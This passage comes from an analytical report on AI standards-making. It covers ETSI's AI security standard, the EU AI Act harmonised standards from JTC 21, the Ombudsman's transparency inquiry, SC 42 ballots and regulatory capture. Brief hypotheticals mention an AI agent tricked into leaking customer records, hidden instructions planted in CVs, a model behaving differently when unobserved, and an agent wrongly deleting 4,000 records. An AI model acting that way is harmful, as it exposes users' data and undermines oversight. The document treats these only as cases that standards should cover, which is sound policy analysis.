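The eleven weeks between the code and the specification understate how long ETSI took. DSIT's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), the web page that announced the code, already listed the numbers of the two planned ETSI documents, so the committee had started preparing before DSIT published the code. Measured from the start of the consultation, the specification took eleven months and the European Standard almost nineteen. ISO/IEC TS 8200 took 32 months from approval to publication as a Technical Specification.

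DSIT could pay for the work. It commissioned a risk assessment, reviews of the existing research and advice, and a survey of 350 businesses, 47% of which had no specific AI security practices. It also hired Kainos, an IT company, to write an implementation guide, which went to ETSI with the code. Most of the IEEE P7000 groups had nothing comparable. DSIT also knew ETSI well because it had led the drafting of earlier ETSI documents on AI security.

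A finished draft helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the C2PA specification was more complete and still stalled. DSIT's draft was unusually easy to adopt because it already used "shall" and "should" as standards bodies do, and DSIT added a scope and a glossary after the consultation to make it look more like a standard. DSIT chose ETSI partly because it publishes its standards for free, gives industry a strong role and usually works quickly.

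The subject was also familiar. One of the reviews found 45 distinct recommendations in 67 existing sources, and companies already control access to their systems, install security updates and prepare for incidents. Much of EN 304 223 extends these routines to models, training data and prompts. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a company certified under ISO/IEC 27001 would already have done part of the work.

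Perhaps the most important reason is that the members, unlike those of the IEEE group on nudging, did not have to agree on a hard value judgement. ETSI committee members can disagree about cost, but they all want to stop attacks such as data poisoning.

### Harm without an attacker

DSIT deliberately limited the consultation to security risks to AI, excluding wider safety and cyber attacks that use AI. Half of the 100 people and organisations who answered a question about gaps thought something was missing. DSIT rejected their suggestions on ethics, bias and safety as out of scope, and pointed to other government work, including the AI Safety Institute and promised legislation for the most powerful models.

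If a hacker tricks a company's AI agent into leaking customer records, the standard applies directly. Some provisions also help when no attacker is involved, such as when the agent misunderstands a request and deletes 4,000 records. The operator must give the agent only the permissions it needs and must have a tested recovery plan. The standard also recommends analysing logs for unexpected behaviour, including behaviour with causes other than attacks, such as gradual changes in the data.

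The standard does almost nothing to stop a customer from using the same model to write malware or plan a poisoning. Developers must test for security before release, but no provision requires them to test whether the model can help someone make a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when nobody is watching. A model that gives dangerous instructions to anyone who asks could pass every required test, because asking for them is not an attack on the model. The 2024 requirement for safeguards on outputs might have caught some of these cases, since a filter outside the model can block a dangerous answer whatever caused it.

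The standard does more about the theft of model weights. Someone who steals the weights of a powerful model can run it without its developer's safeguards. After the consultation, DSIT added a provision that developers "shall" put proportionate protections in place where weights could be confidential. This is one of the few requirements in the text that bear on catastrophic misuse, but it covers a start-up's translation model and a model with dangerous knowledge of biology in the same terms, and leaves the developer to decide what is proportionate.

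ETSI has announced another document, TR 104 159, that will apply the principles to generative AI and cover deepfakes and misinformation, which a model can produce without being attacked. It will be a Technical Report, so it cannot add requirements to the standard.

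## The harmonised standards for the EU AI Act

The harmonised standards for the EU AI Act began with legislation, whereas in the earlier cases somebody wrote a text and then looked for a standards body to adopt it. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards that supply the technical detail. The two organisations gave the job to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. The Commission recognised the first of these standards in October 2026, almost three and a half years after its request.

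### What the Commission asked for

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used in certain sensitive areas, such as education, employment or the courts, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must manage the system's risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight. The Act states many of these requirements only in general terms. Under Article 9, for example, the risk that remains after the provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical limit.

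Since 1985, EU product law has set "essential requirements" and left standards to fill in the details for products such as toys and medical devices. The AI Act extends this method to fundamental rights for the first time, as the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell point out in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the Brussels lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory. A laboratory can test whether a toy catches fire, but whether a ranking of job applicants is fair depends partly on what people think fairness is.

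The Commission issued its request on 22 May 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that matches the final law. The request covers ten subjects. The last column of the table applies them to the imaginary firm from the section on ISO/IEC 42001, whose software ranks job applicants. The software is high-risk because it is used in recruitment.

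| Subject | Article | What a standard could settle for the recruitment software |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Which harms to applicants the firm has to look for, and how it decides that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | Whether the CVs used in training resemble those of future applicants |
| Record keeping | 12 | What the software logs about each ranking |
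| Transparency | 13 | What the firm tells employers about the software's limits |
| Human oversight | 14 | How a recruiter can overrule a ranking |
| Accuracy | 15 | How to measure whether the ranking is right |
| Robustness | 15 | What happens if a CV has an unusual layout |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | How the software copes with hidden instructions in a CV |
| Quality management | 17 | Which procedures the firm needs and who is in charge of them |
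| Conformity assessment | 43 | How someone checks all of the above |

The request does not cover general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and agents, which have their own chapter in the Act. For now, a voluntary code of practice guides their developers. JTC 21's standards will therefore matter a great deal in areas such as hiring, but the EU deals with the risk of a model helping somebody make a weapon under that separate chapter.

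### How the presumption of conformity works

The Commission checks a standard against the Act and the standardisation request before citing it in the Official Journal. Citation triggers the presumption of compliance.

A rejected applicant might complain to a national authority about a firm's recruitment software. If the firm has followed a cited standard on risk management, the authority assumes at first that the firm complied with Article 9. To rebut this, the authority would have to show that the firm departed from the standard or that the software breaks the law anyway. Without a standard, the firm has to make its own case that its precautions are good enough.

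Companies can prove compliance without following the standards, but few will want to. Following them also lets providers of some biometric systems assess their own products, which would otherwise need an outside assessor. Providers of most other high-risk systems can assess their own products either way, so a standard is often the only detailed test of a product before sale.

If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a cited standard falls short of the law, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

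### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21 could build on standards that SC 42 had already published on several of the ten subjects. Large companies had a reason to want Europe to use those texts, since they could then follow one set of rules everywhere. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global players want European standards "as close to international standards as possible".

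The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, the obvious candidate for quality management, against Article 17 of the Act and found it unsuitable, because the two texts mean different things by "risk" and their management systems have different purposes. The Commission's earlier letter, *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), explains that ISO means risk to the organisation, while the Act means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

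The recruitment firm's software puts forward 40% of applicants without a career gap and 26% of those with one. If the firm looks only at its own objectives, it might estimate a 2% chance each year of a €500,000 claim, an average of €10,000 a year. Over five years that comes to €50,000, while repairing the software would cost €80,000, so a manager could in good conscience accept the risk and do nothing.

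The Act first considers the harm to applicants. For every 1,000 applicants with a career gap, the software puts forward 140 fewer than it would at the other group's rate. The applicants bear this harm rather than the firm, so the firm leaves it out of its calculation unless someone sues.

The Commission's contrast is slightly too sharp, since the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 covers effects on people outside the organisation. But the standard lets the firm decide how to respond to the results, while the Act does not.

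The Commission accepts that some international standards may fit the Act, partly because European experts helped to write them. CEN and CENELEC can adopt those that fit and submit them for citation.

### The risk management draft

The risk management standard has to solve the hardest part of this problem. JTC 21's Working Group 2 is responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Its convenor comes from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded organisation that represents small firms.

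CEN and CENELEC keep working drafts inside their own committees until the public enquiry, the stage at which anyone can comment through a national body. But the Commission's criteria for judging the draft are public. They come from a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, a harmonised standard should:

- be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices;
- contain tests that other people can repeat and that show objectively whether a product complies;
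- set requirements for the product, and not for the company's skills or resources;
- avoid interpreting the law.

Three invented clauses for the recruitment software show what these criteria do.

| Possible clause | How it fares |
|---|---|
| "The provider shall define criteria for acceptable risk." | Fails. One firm can choose 60% and another 80%, and both comply. |
| "The provider shall employ staff with expertise in discrimination." | Fails. It concerns the company and not the software. |
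| "The provider shall compare the selection rates of the groups in Annex A, using the method in Annex B. The lower rate shall be at least 80% of the higher." | Passes the first three criteria. |

The first clause is close to what ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The third would force the firm to change its software, whose ratio of 65% is below the required 80%. The 80% figure comes from a rule of thumb that American regulators use for hiring.

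However, the third clause is hard to reconcile with the fourth criterion. The Act requires risk to be acceptable, so a committee that writes "80%" is interpreting what "acceptable" means. If it leaves the number out, the firm decides. Since somebody has to pick the threshold, it seems that no wording can both remove the firm's choice and avoid interpreting the Act.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a critic of the EU's approach, argues that the Act hands private organisations questions that legislators, or judges in the case of violations, normally settle. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told the group that a company could complete every prescribed step for finding and treating bias "and then the harm may still be there". Hallensleben agreed that a standard about process makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

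As a compromise, the standard could fix the groups, the test method and the sample size, and require the provider to record the result, while leaving the threshold to the provider. The provider could still accept 65%, but an authority could compare that figure directly with a competitor's 85% and ask for an explanation. This would be much better than a standard that lets each provider measure something different, though applicants would still depend on the authority having time to ask.

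According to Shrishak, drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, and companies offer their internal policies. A company with a policy on acceptable risk can send it in, while a trade union or a small firm usually has nothing comparable. The first draft of a harmonised standard can therefore have several authors whom the public can't identify, unlike the first drafts of IEEE 7000 and the British security code.

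In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts against the checklist. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, with how the standards fit together, and with their structure and scope. The Commission did not say which drafts had which problems.

### What had reached the Official Journal by late 2026

The first finished standard was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026.

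It is not surprising that EN 18286 came first, since companies and auditors have decades of experience with quality management, and a standard on procedures can avoid most questions about how much harm is too much. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to have the management system that Article 17 requires. That presumption does not cover the quality of the provider's data or whether its product's risks are acceptable under Article 9.

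JTC 21 also works on subjects beyond the ten requested. In the autumn of 2024 Hallensleben published a dashboard of several dozen projects, on subjects from terminology to managing bias, and remarked that it was highly unusual for a committee to release this kind of information. By May 2025 the committee listed eleven published documents, including standards, Technical Specifications and Technical Reports. None had yet been cited for the AI Act, so they gave companies advice but no legal protection.

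### Delays and the faster procedure

CEN and CENELEC were originally supposed to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025 but missed that date by a wide margin. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said it was concerned about the delay and had urged both organisations to act.

The delay probably had several causes. The committee began work while the law was still changing, and got its final instructions in 2025. It had to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements, which nobody had done before. It also had to reject or rework the international texts that would have been the quickest solution. Large committees that work by consensus are slow, and this one kept growing, from over 160 participants at its May 2025 plenary in Stavanger to about 200 at the one in Copenhagen later that year.

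In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed, as an exceptional measure, to let a draft standard go straight to publication if it passes its public enquiry. Normally, countries comment and vote on a draft during the enquiry, then hold a separate formal vote on the revised text. The boards also planned for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts.

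Skipping the second vote saves months, but it removes a country's chance to reject the text after seeing how the committee dealt with the comments. If Sweden votes yes at the enquiry and asks for a stricter test of the recruitment software, it cannot vote against the text later if the editors ignore the request. Similarly, a drafting group of ten can agree on a clause much faster than a hundred people can, but organisations with only one AI expert are less likely to be in it.

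Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if the harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. Like the standards, these rules give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning to use this power and was considering guidance to fill the gaps, but it did not rule out common specifications if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

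### New dates for the high-risk duties

The EU instead gave everybody more time. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes to its digital laws, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 later amended the AI Act's dates. The new date for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act is December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

| Duties | Original start | New start |
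|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas, such as recruitment (Annex III) | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | August 2026 | Unchanged |

Without the deferral, providers would have had to comply from August 2026, more than two months before the Commission cited the first standard. Small firms would have suffered most, since they can't easily pay lawyers to work out what "acceptable" means. The deferral did not change the duties for any of the eight categories in Annex III.

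The deferral means that applicants, pupils and others affected by these systems wait another 16 months for protection. It also weakens the pressure on the committee. Companies that would rather have no binding rules lose nothing from slower drafting if they expect lawmakers to move the date again. There is no evidence that anybody in JTC 21 delayed the work for this reason, but a deadline that the EU has already moved once is less credible.

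### Counting the people in the room

The request obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and civil society to take part. They do not publish who the experts are or who employs them, so Corporate Europe Observatory tried to count them by searching for people who said online, often on LinkedIn, that they worked in JTC 21, and by following the links and tags between their posts. It also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards.

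| Group | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |
| Total | 143 | 100% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55% of the sample. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one representative. Nearly a quarter worked for American corporations. The group found four current employees each of Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two of Amazon and at least one of Google.

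The count covers only people who advertise their work, which consultants have more reason to do than civil servants. The Commission, which can see the membership list, put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 people counted, the share from companies and consultancies could be between 39% and 68%, depending on who the other 57 were, and the share from civil society could be as low as 6.5%.

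In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry still had the majority, and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. A year later it gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness had sent out in March 2025. According to the questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

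These findings can both be true. A self-employed consultant who ticked "independent" in the questionnaire would count as non-industry there and as a consultant in the other survey. Counting everyone in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample except company employees gives 89 of 143, or 62%, which is also "more than half". The disagreement may therefore be mostly about consultants, who do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many experts answered or what the categories meant.

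Neither count measures influence. A company with offices in several EU countries can join the national body in each and place people in several delegations. One anonymous expert described seven people from different countries who supported the same position and turned out to have "the same line manager". The Commission had not asked ETSI, where companies are direct members, to write these standards, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. National delegations limit company influence less than they seem to if the same companies can join many of them.

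### Help for the smaller participants

The EU pays four organisations to represent interests that would otherwise be missing from standards work. On average, the consumer group ANEC receives €1.37 million a year in operating grants, the environmental group ECOS €833,000 and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million in grants for specific activities. This money covers all their standards work, from machinery to AI. All four have representatives in JTC 21. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while ECOS mostly follows the drafts.

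ETUC and Small Business Standards started the inclusiveness task group in January 2023, and ETUC leads it. The group's best-known product is ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which reports on JTC 21, SC 42 and other bodies for people who might want to join them. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described their transparency measures to the Commission, and anyone can read it online.

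The newsletter is useful because so little else is public. ETUC's June 2025 edition, for example, reports the attendance at Stavanger and the Commission's warning there that the standards had to be ready on time. But it can't replace access to the drafts. The December 2025 edition says all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies for details. A nurses' union that wants to know how JTC 21 defines acceptable risk would learn from the newsletter that a draft exists, but would have to join a national committee to read it.

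### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit, so the complaint was about the Commission. The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, require consultants to disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

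| Date | Step in case 1974/2025/MIK |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | Corporate Europe Observatory complains |
| 26 September 2025 | The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opens an inquiry with 13 questions |
| 12 February 2026 | The Commission replies |
| 30 April 2026 | Anjinho asks for a meeting on transparency |
| 25 November 2026 | Decision: no maladministration |
| 27 November 2026 | The Ombudsman's office announces the outcome |

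The first dispute was over the Commission's statement in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. In the opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

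The Commission then accepted that it has duties before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. It had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems early, but do not write the text or vote.

The second dispute was about secrecy. A 2024 judgment, *Public.Resource.Org*, held that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to extend that reasoning to the drafting process. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial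 interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards.

The Commission had a reasonable legal case. Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had not ruled on documents about the process. By the Commission's own reasoning, though, the public interest in access has applied to EN 18286 since its citation in October 2026, yet the minutes that would explain its wording are still not public.

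The commercial argument is a better reason to withhold drafts than names. Someone who can read a nearly finished draft for free may not buy the standard, but publishing a list of experts and their employers would not reduce CEN's sales. The Commission also cited data protection, which is a fair concern for individuals, but IEEE already requires participants to disclose their employer and anyone else who pays for their work. CEN and CENELEC could make the same disclosure a condition of joining.

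Corporate Europe Observatory also proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every company that makes AI systems, and much of the technical knowledge with them. This is a good reason not to ban people with an interest, but it doesn't justify keeping the interest secret, because company engineers could disclose theirs and still take part.

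Anjinho closed the case without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

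The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports suggestions that the Commission can decline, so the outcome is less of a victory for the complainant than the title may suggest. Before the decision, however, the complaint led the Commission to describe its February 2025 review, its checklist and its reasons for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 in a public document. This is more than outsiders usually learn about a harmonised standard before the standard is published.

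### The proposal to reform the system

In October 2026, before the Ombudsman had decided, the Commission's proposal to replace the 2012 regulation on European standardisation was already public. The regulation governs how the Commission requests standards, cites them and funds participants. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an article for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) writes that the existing system's problems included the uncertain legal status of harmonised standards, limited access to them, and poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. JTC 21 has encountered all three problems.

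The proposal covers new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, easier access to standards, a Chief Standardisation Officer and a centre of excellence. It also covers "designated" standards organisations and requests made through common specifications. The last two could matter most for AI if they give the Commission a practical alternative when CEN and CENELEC are late. OpenForum Europe welcomed the proposal and expects open-source communities to benefit.

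Small businesses were less pleased. Their European association, SMEunited, fears that the proposal would reduce their role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation, according to a statement in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). Most standards have nothing to do with legislation, and a small manufacturer may care more about whether its parts fit a customer's machine than about the AI Act. A system designed around the Commission's requests could serve that manufacturer badly.

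The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, and EU laws of this kind often take more than a year. The new rules will probably come too late to affect most of JTC 21's first set of standards, which providers need well before December 2027, but they could apply to the revisions. The Commission could act on the Ombudsman's suggestions without waiting for a new law, for instance by making the publication of experts' affiliations a condition of its next request.

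## Who takes part, and whether vendors capture the process

Critics of JTC 21 suspect that companies write the rules meant to bind them. Counting the seats companies hold can't settle that, and most committees hide their disagreements. SC 42 discloses some of its own. At its October 2024 plenary in Versailles, it asked for ballots on six new projects and recorded which countries objected or abstained.

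### Six proposals and twelve objections

| Project | Editor's country | Objections | Abstentions | Start | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25623, describing machine learning models | China | UK, US | 7 | April 2025 | Registered |
| TS 25569, removing personal details from training data | India | US | 1 | February 2025 | Registered |
| TS 25570, assessing reliability | India | Australia, UK, US | 3 | February 2025 | Working draft, May 2026 |
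| TS 25571, template for ethical issues | Korea | Germany, UK | 2 | February 2025 | Committee draft, June 2026 |
| 25589, teamwork between people and machines | Japan | None | 1 | April 2025 | Committee draft, July 2026 |
| 25590, quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Germany, UK, US | 4 | February 2025 | Registered |

The start dates come from DIN's project pages. The latest stage of *Framework for human-machine teaming* also comes from its DIN page, and the other stages come from ISO's June 2026 list and the Serbian standards body ISS.

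The United Kingdom and the United States each objected to four of the six proposals, and Brazil abstained on all of them. SC 42 launched every ballot anyway. ISO registered all six as projects, so each must have won its two-thirds majority and found enough experts. The objections kept no topic off the programme, even though both objecting countries have large AI industries and the United States runs the committee's secretariat.

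Drafting has been slow since. ISO's June 2026 list still showed four of the six projects as only registered, more than a year after they started, though one of them, on teamwork between people and machines, had a committee draft by July. The proposal form for the ethics template, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Example template for documenting ethical issues of an AI system* (2024), gives a planned publication date of December 2027, but the template reached the committee stage six months later than the form planned. The number of objections doesn't predict the delays well. The template drew two and is among the furthest along, while the project on training data drew one and has barely begun. That project's first outline, *Proposed Draft Outline for Artificial Intelligence — Implementation guidance on de-identification of data*, was only a list of headings, so its content depends on who contributes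 text.

The resolutions don't give reasons for the objections. Some may have been about overlap, since an existing SC 42 quality model already covers reliability. The new project also has a narrow aim. According to its *Outline for Form 4*, a reliability assessment estimates how long a system will run without failure, and does not determine whether its output is correct, fair or safe. A country short of experts could reasonably ask whether such an assessment needs its own document.

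### Rivalry between countries

All six editors came from Asia, and all twelve objections came from Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. This split suggests that geopolitics played a role, but it isn't conclusive because the October ballots included no Western-led proposal for comparison.

At the previous plenary, in April 2024, ISO/IEC recorded four requests for ballots. One had a German editor, one had an editor from the OECD, and one had a Chinese and an American editor, and nobody objected to these three. The United States objected to the fourth, which had a Korean editor. Over both meetings, six of the seven proposals whose editors were all from Asia drew an objection, and none of the other three did. If the six objections had been spread at random over the ten proposals, the chance that none fell on those three would be about one in thirty.

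That is suggestive, but ten ballots is a small sample, and the Korean proposal may have met resistance because it was a second attempt. The British record also points to a more ordinary explanation. In October the United Kingdom also objected to extra time for two projects edited by a German and a Canadian, so it seems to want a smaller number of projects, finished on time. The American objections fit the geopolitical reading better, since all four in October were to projects with Indian or Chinese editors, though the United States let the Korean and Japanese ones pass.

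Editing posts are spread across several countries rather than concentrated in China and the United States. In October 2024 SC 42 re-appointed editors and co-editors to 27 posts. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four each, Korea three, and China and the United States two each. Working group leadership tends to stay with one country. Judging by ISO/IEC JTC 1's committee history and later lists, the convenor has always been American for the working group on data, Chinese for computational approaches, Japanese for applications and Irish for trustworthiness.

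ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 19 leadership posts. The United States and Ireland hold four each, Japan three and the United Kingdom two. No Latin American country holds one, and neither does India, which supplied half of the October editors.

### Who stands behind a country's vote

Each national body forms its position in a "mirror committee", a domestic group that follows the international one. DIN, the German body, has a separate group for each subject, so one follows the ethics template and another follows the project on training data. Members discuss a draft, agree on comments and instruct the delegation, and the national body then casts a single vote in SC 42.

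A country's vote doesn't show who sits in its mirror group or how they were divided. Suppose a mirror group has twelve members: five from software companies, two consultants, two from certification firms, and one each from a university, a ministry and a consumer group. If eleven support a draft and the consumer representative opposes it, the country votes yes, just as it would if all twelve agreed or if the split were seven to five.

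A proposal in a country's name can also have company staff behind it. In June 2024 ANSI, the US standards body, proposed guidance on certifying AI products. The proposal form, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), lists a contact with a Microsoft address and a project leader, Susanne Kuch, with an address at DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body. Kuch also edited ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for firms that certify AI management systems. People who know how certification works have written the rules for it, and their organisations gain when certification grows.

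That project reached the Draft International Standard stage by June 2026, ahead of schedule. Nobody has shown that Microsoft or DAkkS slanted the text. But the project had paid specialists and started with a draft, and in under two years it reached a stage that most of the October projects are far from reaching.

Smaller companies use the same route. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Terminology and concepts for domain engineering of AI systems* (2024), a proposal balloted alongside the six, has a project leader with an address at Numalis, a French company that sells tools for checking AI systems. The project is partly meant to support standards for assessing products. The ethics template's project leader, by contrast, is at KETI, a Korean research institute.

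You can learn little about an expert from the country they are listed under. SC 42 listed Marta Janczarski under Canada when she edited ISO/IEC 42001, and since 2025 she has led the working group on foundational standards on behalf of Ireland.

Proposers use Form 4 to describe how the standard will benefit consumers, workers and non-governmental organisations. In the form for domain engineering, all three entries read "Identify domain-specific risks of AI systems". The labour entry for the ethics template lists less "violence and abuse of workers" as a benefit, though a documentation template is unlikely to achieve that. Proposers write these entries themselves, and a ballot can pass without any union or consumer group having seen them.

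Liaison organisations bring other perspectives into the process, but industry groups can be liaisons too. The two category A liaisons that SC 42 approved in October 2024 were a society of film and television engineers and MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks.

### What a seat costs, and who fills it

ISO does not pay the people who write its standards. Employers cover their time and travel, and some national bodies also charge for a committee seat.

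The workload is heavy. Filip counted 41 online meetings of the trustworthiness group between the April and October plenaries of 2024, six of them on human oversight alone. Take an invented patients' organisation that wants to follow that one project for a year:

| Item | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve calls, half a day each with the reading | 6 | €2,400 |
| Two plenary weeks | 10 | €4,000 |
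| Meetings and comments at home | 4 | €1,600 |
| Travel to one plenary in Europe and one in Asia | – | €4,000 |
| Total | 20 | €12,000 |

These prices assume €400 for a day's work. About half of the roughly 250 people at a plenary join online, which saves them the travel but not the twenty days of work. A large AI developer could easily afford €12,000 for a seat. The European Trade Union Confederation's average EU grant would pay for about thirty seats if it were spent on nothing else, but SC 42 alone had 61 active projects in September 2025.

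SC 42 had more than 800 experts by then, and 49 P-members, up from 33 in 2021. More than a third of its member countries are developing countries. Its parent committee, JTC 1, is less global. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 P-members for its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo, 13 of them European. Nigeria and South Africa were the only ones from Africa, and Brazil the only one from Latin America.

Member countries don't always take a position. More than a quarter of the countries abstained on both the generative AI guide and the specification about bias. A country may abstain for diplomatic reasons, but often it abstains because it has nobody who knows the subject.

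SC 42 does not publish a breakdown of its experts by employer, so the figures here on civil society and universities cover other bodies. Civil society made up about a third of the early IEEE group on algorithmic bias but only 9% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample of JTC 21, and it has no vote on C2PA's steering committee. These counts use different categories and years, so they support only the rough conclusion that civil society and universities are best represented where individuals can join for free, and least represented where membership runs through companies or invitations.

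### A test for capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), asked for more proof of capture than critics usually offer. They argued that a critic must say what the public interest required, show that the rule moved away from it towards the industry, and show that the industry caused the shift.

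For a standard, that gives three conditions:

- **Text.** An earlier draft, or another participant's proposal, was stricter than what the committee adopted.
- **Direction.** The change spares vendors a duty or a cost and leaves somebody else worse off.
- **Cause.** Vendors pushed for the change, and no procedural rule or widely accepted technical reason explains it as well.

A majority of seats satisfies none of these. It shows that vendors could have changed the text, which is a reason to look.

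SC 42's project on AI nudging shows why the condition about cause matters. In October 2024 the trustworthiness group cut third-party audits from the project's scope. Filip gives the reason as "not to violate CA neutrality". CA stands for conformity assessment, and ISO's drafting rules require a standard to leave open whether the maker, the customer or an outside body checks conformity. The deletion also removed self-assessment. The cut may suit companies that would rather not be audited, but unless someone finds a company's comment asking for it, this is an editor applying a rule.

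The test can't detect any influence that comes before the first draft. If nobody proposes a shutdown test, no draft will contain one and no comment will remove it. Kris Shrishak describes this kind of influence, with companies offering their internal policies when a JTC 21 group has yet to draft anything. Detecting it would require knowing what consumer groups and academics asked for at the start and didn't get.

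### Other explanations for a room full of vendors

Most people who know how to test large models work for the companies that build them. If expertise alone explains these companies' role in the process, their engineers should sometimes support rules that cost their employers money, because they know the rules work. Checking whether the engineers do this would require the countries' comments.

**Free-riding.** Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. A million job applicants would each gain slightly from a stricter standard on recruitment software, but none of them will spend twenty days a year working on it. On this account, vendors make up most of a committee because others stay away, and the resulting text is typically thin or late. The evidence for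 this is fairly good. Two meetings of SC 42's project on the robustness of neural networks were cancelled for lack of contributions, and Filip asked for "more robust expert engagement". Meetings would not be cancelled for that reason if vendors were fighting to control the committee.

Microsoft, Huawei and a small French toolmaker want different things, as do the US and Chinese governments. Rivals can stop each other from writing a private advantage into a standard, or build their own alternative, as Apple did with its system for signing photos. But rivals also have interests in common. Every developer would rather a standard recommend an expensive test ("should") than require it ("shall"). Competition therefore protects the public much better from one dominant vendor than from the industry as a whole.

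These explanations can all be true at once, and none rules out capture. Experts can still have a stake in the outcome, and vendors can control the process more easily when few others take part.

### The case for capture, and the reply

The case for capture is that the standards repeatedly leave burdensome decisions to vendors, and that vendors or their advisers took part each time. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. EN 304 223 requires a log but doesn't require anybody to read it. C2PA leaves the use of credentials to the companies that could attach them. The outline of the generative AI guide, a project led by an Alibaba employee, assigns responsibility for malicious use to everyone except the model's developer. On this view, capture doesn't require a suspicious edit, because a committee will never seriously consider a limit that would burden all its members.

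The best argument against vendor capture is that standards also lack product limits when few big vendors helped write them. IEEE 7000, which grew out of an academic's textbook, sets no limit on any product, and the IEEE group on emulated empathy settled on duties to examine and document despite its worries about whitewashing. Disagreement over values explains this at least as well as vendor influence does. ISO's rules also bar product limits from management system standards, regardless of who takes part.

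The reply seems to me better at explaining why standards describe processes than at explaining their details. Disagreement about ethics doesn't explain why the generative AI outline leaves developers out of one row of a table. If vendor influence decides anything, it probably decides details such as who has a duty, how often they must carry it out, and whether a recommendation becomes a requirement.

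### The eight cases

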